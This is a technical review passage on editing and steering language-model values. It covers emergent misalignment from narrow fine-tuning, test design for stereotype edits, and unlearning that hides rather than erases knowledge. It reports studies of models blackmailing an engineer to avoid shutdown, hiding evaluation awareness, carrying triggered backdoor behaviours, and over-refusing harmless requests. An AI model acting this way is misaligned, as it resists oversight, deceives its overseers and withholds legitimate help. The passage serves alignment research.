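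The threshold seems to transfer to other languages less well than the direction does. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages and found that each language's own axis changed the rate of harmful answers by only about 2 percentage points more than the English axis did. They did not apply the cap in other languages, so its effect on the quality of ordinary answers there is unknown. Setting the threshold separately for each language could avoid much of the problem.

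### When narrow training changes character

Narrow training data can also have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. The educational exception suggests that the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as on the flawed code.

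Later experiments produced the same effect with other subjects, such as risky financial advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the highest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from forgetting, in which any further training weakens earlier safety training, rather than from the bad content.

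Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment limited to one subject. They compared the two on efficiency, meaning how well a solution fits the data for the size of the change it requires, and stability, meaning how well it survives small disturbances.

A simple made-up example shows why a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice on a prompt with activation x is w · x, and training starts with w at zero. Financial questions have the activation (2, 1) and medical questions have (2, −1), where the first coordinate represents asking for advice and the second represents the subject. The training data contain only financial questions, on which the tendency must reach 5.

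| Solution | w | Length of w | Financial questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 | 3 |
| Narrow | (1.25, 2.5) | 2.80 | 5 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the narrow one needs a 25 per cent larger change because it has to cancel the effect on medical questions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the general solution whatever the speed of training, because every update from a financial question moves w along (2, 1). If the data also include medical questions with a required tendency of zero, only the narrow solution fits.

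Results from real models are consistent with this picture. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data at least as well but was less misaligned elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference, though they tried this with only one model and one dataset. They also found that the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the two changed. In the invented model, the overlap between financial and medical questions also determines how much of the effect spreads.

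The spread of misalignment is partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how misaligned the answers to individual questions became. An editor could use these predictions to choose which unrelated questions to test first, but not to rule out side effects.

To keep an edit narrow, an editor therefore needs examples of where it should not apply. This is clearest for weight edits and trained vectors, which an optimiser finds much as it finds the weights in fine-tuning. It also applies to a difference of means, since subtracting the mean for good financial advice from the mean for bad leaves whatever bad advice on all subjects has in common. *Selective Generalization* tried to confine bad behaviour to medical questions in Qwen3-8B, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Even with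 these examples, it reports a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. The experiment with educational code suggests also making the reason for the behaviour explicit in the examples.

### Training on reasons and training on the test

Good behaviour can also spread, depending on what the training teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Some of the training data put the model in similar dilemmas, and some had it advise a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests.

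| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, even though its training set was far smaller and contained nothing resembling the test. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought the last two datasets equally good.

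The advice data differed in quality as well as subject. In the final step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19 per cent, hardly lower than before training, so giving advice was not enough by itself. Good reasoning was not enough either, because the dilemmas with ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour on the test to the same level as the rewritten advice but did not improve the audit results.

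Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of them resembled the test. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents like these can affect what a model learns from later training. Two models given the same fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had first been trained on.

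Reinforcement learning can also produce a broad improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5 per cent of a model's training to conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests, the model did better than one that received only standard training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

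But good character doesn't seem to be a single quantity that training can increase. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared various OpenAI models' scores on many alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.11 between tests, so a model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely than others to do well on another.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, narrow training changes behaviour too broadly. The difference may depend on how probable the training examples already are under the model. A model with safety training gives malicious answers a low probability, so learning them requires a large change, and a change of character may be the easiest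 one available. The first set of dilemmas in the table used answers that Claude had written, which were already probable, so training on them could change the model only a little. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Narrow training can also generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. For each failure, the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, so a method that suited only one kind of test would have scored poorly. This may be why their results generalized better than Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt.

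Training can teach a model when and why to behave differently, which is a clear advantage over steering its whole character. A persona vector only moves activations along one direction, and a cap only limits how far they move. But an edit is easy to adjust. If a cap spoils fiction, a developer can lower its threshold or switch it off for novelists, while a model that has learned the wrong lesson from its training data has to be retrained.

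## Choosing a level and testing coverage

Steering edits are easy to apply and remove, so a developer can try several levels before settling on one. The table gives a procedure for this. Experiments support some of its steps, and the rest are inferences from results on related edits.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the target and the behaviours that must not change | Experiments on over-refusal and hallucination |
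| Check whether one direction fits several contexts | Correlations across many behaviours, but no tested cut-off |
| Try edits at several levels, a prompt and random directions | Experiments support both baselines; trying several levels is an inference |
| Compare the candidates at equal efficacy | Inference from how effects grow with strength |
| Test harms and phrasings that the examples left out | Experiments on harm categories, jailbreaks and deliberate forgetting |
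| Choose the narrowest edit that covers the target and passes the other tests | Inference |

Suppose a developer wants a model to write fewer demeaning stereotypes, meaning generalisations that present a group as inferior. The developer could edit at the level of harm in general, prejudice against any group, or gender stereotypes alone.

### Stating the target and what must not change

Defining the target takes more than naming a topic. Demeaning stereotypes often appear in answers to harmless requests, such as a request for a story about a nurse and a surgeon. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may barely activate on that prompt, and refusing to write the story would be wrong anyway. Even the "harm" edit should therefore be computed from contrasting answers, such as versions of the same story with and without the stereotype.

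A usable statement might be that the model should not assert or imply that a group is inferior, in any kind of writing, unless the user asks it to depict or discuss that view. The exception helps identify what the edit must leave unchanged. The model should still explain why most nurses are women, describe the history of discrimination, write a sexist character in a novel, and judge an individual on the evidence. It should also keep refusing requests for abusive content.

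Developers of steering methods have often skipped this step. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier benchmarks and methods and found that eight had checked fluency or general abilities. Only two had checked behaviour close to the target, one of them partially, and none had checked whether that behaviour survived a change in conditions such as a jailbreak.

### Checking whether one direction fits several contexts

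The developer might collect pairs of respectful and demeaning answers about jobs, family life, sport and leadership, and subtract the demeaning answer's activation from the respectful one's in each pair. Steering is less reliable when these differences point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how closely such differences agreed for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using the cosine similarity between each difference and the average vector.

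For n differences scaled to length one, that measure depends on A, the average similarity between two of them:

average similarity to the mean = √(A + (1 − A) ÷ n)

With many pairs and A at 0.25, the result is about 0.5. With only ten pairs, the result is 0.32 even if the differences have nothing in common, because each difference is included in the average. Comparing the average with differences from new examples avoids this error.

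The developer can also compute a separate direction for each context, but sampling noise makes such directions look less alike than they are. To correct for this, the developer computes two directions from separate samples of the same context and records their similarity, r. Then, approximately,

corrected similarity = observed similarity between two contexts ÷ √(r₁ r₂)

Suppose the directions for jobs and family life have a similarity of 0.45. If r is 0.6 in both contexts, the corrected value is 0.75, which means much of the apparent disagreement is noise and more examples would help. If r is 0.95, the corrected value is 0.47 and the contexts really differ.

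No study supports a cut-off for rejecting an edit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Low similarity between vectors, like high granularity, is therefore a reason to test each context separately, but not enough reason to abandon the edit.

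### Candidates and baselines

The developer needs at least one candidate at each level, and several if the candidates are autoencoder features. Only one of several features with similar descriptions might steer the model's response to a given prompt, as in the sapphire test from the Transformer Circuits Thread.

One baseline is a system prompt containing the same statement of the target. It should be tuned as much as the edits are, because a weak prompt makes any edit look good. In earlier comparisons, prompts often worked as well as edits or better, with less damage. If the prompt does as well here, the developer has little reason to edit the model, unless users can change or override the prompt.

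The other baseline is random directions of the same length, which show how much of an improvement comes from disturbing the model at all. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction that earlier work had suggested for detecting such behaviour worked no better than steering along random ones. The same could happen with stereotypes, since a model that writes confused stories will also write fewer demeaning ones.

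### Equal efficacy

Studies often compare edits at the settings that score best on the target, as Siu and colleagues did. This is a reasonable way to find out what each method can do, but one method may then have fewer side effects only because it changed the target less. Comparing edits at equal strength has the same problem, because one unit of strength can have very different effects along different directions.

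An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of level can matter. Before any edit, 20 per cent of one set of the model's stories contain a demeaning stereotype about gender, 20 per cent of another set contain one about race, and the model refuses 4 per cent of harmless questions about gender. Each unit of edit strength lowers the log-odds of a gender stereotype by 0.3 for the "harm" edit, 0.5 for "prejudice" and 0.8 for "gender stereotypes". It also lowers the log-odds of a racial stereotype by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.05 respectively, and raises the log-odds of a wrongful refusal by 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2.

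| Edit | Gender stereotypes at strength 2 | Wrongful refusals at strength 2 | Strength that cuts gender stereotypes to 5% | Wrongful refusals there | Racial stereotypes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 12% | 6% | 5.2 | 13% | 5% |
| Prejudice | 8% | 6% | 3.1 | 7% | 5% |
| Gender stereotypes | 5% | 6% | 1.9 | 6% | 18% |

At equal strength, all three edits seem to cause the same number of wrongful refusals. At equal efficacy, the "harm" edit causes about twice as many as either of the others. The "harm" edit would also do about seven times as much general damage as the gender edit, by the rule that such damage grows with the square of the strength, if both directions are equally damaging at equal strength.

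The comparison matches the edits on gender stereotypes because that is the part of the target they all share, and it treats coverage of other groups as a separate result. If the developer's target includes every group, "prejudice" is the best choice in this table, since the gender edit leaves racial stereotypes almost unchanged. If the target is only gender, the narrow edit is slightly better. A candidate that can't reach the required efficacy without breaking the model is ruled out, even if it has few side effects at low strengths.

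Research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen knowledge, has a real example of such a comparison. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) used two methods, PINT and RMU, to make models forget people's occupations. Both were nearly equally effective, reducing accuracy on occupations to close to random guessing. But PINT preserved what the models knew about the subjects those people had studied, while RMU did not, even after a search over layers and settings.

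### Tests for the three stereotype edits

The table lists the tests each edit needs. The efficacy test is the same for all three edits and uses new stories, jokes, job advertisements and references that could contain gender stereotypes.

| Part of the test | "Harm" | "Prejudice" | "Gender stereotypes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used to build the edit | Harmful and harmless answers on many subjects | Demeaning and respectful answers about several groups | Demeaning and respectful answers about women and men |
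| Coverage beyond those examples | Each group separately, especially in answers to harmless requests | Groups missing from the examples, such as older or disabled people | New settings, then race, religion, age and disability |
| Harmless requests close to the target | Violent fiction, medical and security questions, history of discrimination | Statistics about groups, prejudiced characters, evidence against an individual | Jobs held mostly by one sex, sex differences in medicine, sexist characters |
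| Behaviour further away | Flattery, moral judgement, mathematics | Political opinions, willingness to disagree with a user | Age bias, opinions on abortion and family policy |
| Failure to look for | Refusals and warnings in place of answers | "Unknown" when the text gives the answer | Fewer gendered words but the same implied claim |

Several entries come from failures described earlier. Raising the gender bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also raised age bias, and steering against prejudice in a legal scenario led a model to deny the evidence. Forecasts of side effects can help decide which distant behaviours to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

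Coverage has to include forms of writing as well as groups. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that facts a model has supposedly forgotten can persist through paraphrases and logical associations. A stereotype can persist in the same way, for instance in a story where no one says that women are indecisive but every woman takes notes while the men decide. Changing the format can matter even more. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), RMU reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 2.48 on questions that required it to recognise something in a picture, but the model still scored 83.91 on text questions about the same things.

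With ten groups and eight forms of writing, the developer has 80 combinations to test. Thirty prompts for each make 2,400, or 240 per group and 300 per form. This is enough to find a group or form that the edit misses entirely, but it is only a rough check on single combinations such as jokes about older people. Testing each group in just one form would take fewer prompts, but in Phi-3 Mini the gaps in protection depended on both the topic and the type of attack.

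The developer can then choose the narrowest edit that covers the whole stated target and keeps the protected behaviours within limits fixed in advance. If the narrow edits leave gaps, the developer can combine several of them or move up a level. If the broad edit spoils harmless answers, restricting when it acts may help. The preference for narrowness applies only among edits that pass, since narrow features have also had distant side effects. The main reason for this preference is that fewer harmless requests lie close to a narrow target, so the developer can test a larger share of them.

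### How many prompts a coverage claim needs

If an edit fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 300 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Establishing that bound for each of 44 categories of harm in a taxonomy therefore takes 44 × 300 = 13,200 prompts. Spreading 300 prompts over all 44 categories leaves about seven in each, and seven passes rule out only failure rates above 35 per cent.

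These numbers apply only if no prompt fails. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and bringing it back to 1 per cent takes 473 prompts with only that one failure. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each category separately. To be 95 per cent confident in all 44 bounds together, a developer can divide the 5 per cent error rate by 44, which raises the requirement to 675 prompts per category and 29,700 in total.

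The calculation also assumes independent prompts, and paraphrases are not independent. If m versions of each prompt have a correlation of ρ in whether they fail, then

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results for versions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, thirty prompts in ten versions each provide about as much evidence as 55 independent tests, so the bound is about 5 per cent. Similarly, BBQ's questions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because they come from only 325 templates.

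Missed failures weaken the bound further. If a judge model detects only 80 per cent of demeaning answers, 300 apparent passes give an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent on the true rate. The choice of detector therefore affects the bound. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

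For stereotypes, a failure rate of 1 per cent may be unachievable, and the developer may only want to know whether the rate fell. Suppose it falls from 20 per cent on 100 prompts before the edit to 5 per cent on 100 different prompts after it. The fall of 15 points has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. Using the same prompts both times usually narrows the interval.

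### Testing many edits on many behaviours

Screening many features creates a different statistical problem, which is false positives. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet tested 29 features on 11 biases, making 319 comparisons. If no feature had any effect, an average of about 16 comparisons would still look significant at the 5 per cent level. That average holds even when the tests are related, for example because all the features are tested on the same questions. But related tests make the number of false positives vary more, so a single study could have far more or fewer than 16.

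The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent level by 319. A change must then be about 3.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 2. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but it will miss many moderate side effects. When the purpose is to find damage, missing a side effect may be worse than raising a false alarm.

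A better approach is to screen in two stages. If 40 of the 319 comparisons look significant in the first stage, up to about 16 of them, or 40 per cent, could be false alarms. Retesting the 40 on new prompts would leave, on average, at most about two false alarms, while most of the large real effects would pass again. The new estimates are also more accurate, because the first stage tends to select effects that chance has exaggerated.

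Testing nine strengths for each feature would raise the number of comparisons from 319 to 2,871, so the developer should choose the strength from the efficacy results before looking at the side effects.

### What existing test sets leave out

Harm taxonomies categorize harm in incompatible ways. CatQA has 11 categories and BeaverTails has 14, while Lee and colleagues used 45 to compute their direction for harmful requests. CatQA puts hate, harassment and violence in one category, so an edit could improve that category's score by reducing violent content alone.

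Developers can find some gaps in coverage only by checking how a benchmark uses its data. Siu and colleagues test refusal with open-ended prompts from SALAD-Bench, but they exclude those tagged "Hate Speech" or "Stereotyping" to avoid overlap with their bias tests. They also keep only unmistakably harmful prompts. In the bias tests, the model only answers multiple-choice questions or says whether it agrees with a statement. An edit against stereotypes could therefore do well on all these tests without anyone checking whether it changed the stories or advertisements the model writes.

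Over-refusal sets such as XSTest, OR-Bench and PatchBench's harmless neighbours mainly measure whether the model refuses. They can miss a model that responds to "Why are most nurses women?" with a lecture on stereotypes instead of an answer. Someone editing a model's stereotypes will have to write such questions and score the answers for accuracy and relevance.

Automated audits, in which one AI system investigates another, can find problems that nobody put in a test set. In a blind audit run by Shone and Dunlap, Claude Opus 5.5 examined 68 small sets of fine-tuned weights, 58 of which contained a hidden behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits using only the model's outputs, in 61 per cent when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75 per cent when it also had readings from individual neurons. These details come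 from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on their work.

Some behaviours never appeared in the outputs. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. With neuron readings, the auditor still identified this behaviour in all three attempts. The percentages may be somewhat too high because the judge was also Claude Opus 5.5, though it graded against a description of each model's training.

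An audit may also change the behaviour it is meant to observe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text, and reports cases from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Lindsey adds that reading outputs may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These are reasons to include ordinary user requests when auditing a value edit, and to inspect activations where possible.

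### Why multiple-choice tests miss damage to written answers

A multiple-choice test needs only one correct token, while a written answer may need hundreds. Suppose an edit gives each token a 0.5 per cent chance of sending the text off course. A one-letter answer then fails 0.5 per cent of the time. An answer of 200 tokens goes wrong at some point with a probability of

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

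Real errors are not independent, and models sometimes recover from them, but the difference in length remains.

Some multiple-choice tests also miss damage because they compare only the probabilities of the listed options. If an edit moves half of the model's probability from all four options to meaningless tokens, the same option still comes first and the score doesn't change, even though a user would receive nonsense half the time. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

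A broken model can score well on a test of the target. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes unlearning experiments in which an existing method left a model repeating a single word when asked where someone lived, and giving the same word when asked the hair colour of a person in a photograph. This model would have scored well on a test that counted only disclosures of private facts, so the researchers also scored whether answers were coherent and whether the model could still describe images.

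Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate a loss too. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. The model still had the knowledge, since suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. An edit that strengthens refusal could lower a benchmark score in the same way. A developer can ask for written answers to the same questions to distinguish refusal from lost knowledge.

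### Knowledge that survives a passed test

A model that passes an unlearning test may still have the knowledge it was trained to forget. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported results on public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

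The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on it. Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

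The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seemed to let the answer form in the middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Other methods, the ones that looked most successful on the standard test, worked more like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text, which disrupted the model's internal processing. When Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from the activations of models treated with K-FADE or CUT, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to bring suppressed answers back to first place.

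*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes RMU and NPO as erasure rather than hiding, because prompts do not recover the knowledge and its reading of the activations finds no more knowledge than it does for facts the model never knew. It acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to call knowledge erased when no prompt can recover it but changing the weights may.

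However, prompts can sometimes recover information that a model seems to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which researchers did this by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

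Value edits have a more modest aim than unlearning. A developer who steers a model against demeaning stereotypes wants it to stop expressing them but still know enough about them to discuss them, so hidden knowledge is not a failure in itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that feature edits and steering, when used for unlearning, can reduce how often a model expresses something without guaranteeing that the information is gone. A passed test is therefore evidence only about the forms of request it included and the model in its tested state.

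This suggests two further tests, though both are inferences from unlearning. After the edit, the developer can compare the probabilities of a demeaning sentence and a respectful one in the same story. If the demeaning sentence is only slightly less likely, a small change in the prompt may bring it back. If other people will fine-tune the model, the developer should also repeat the coverage tests after a short round of ordinary training. *Forget What Comes Next* notes that such training can undo learned refusals.

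The backdoor-like methods also suggest how a stereotype edit could pass its tests by mistake. The edit might disrupt the model's processing whenever a text mentions women or men. The model would then produce few coherent stereotypes, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge could stay normal. The failure would show in its written answers to harmless questions about gender, such as how heart attack symptoms differ between women and men.
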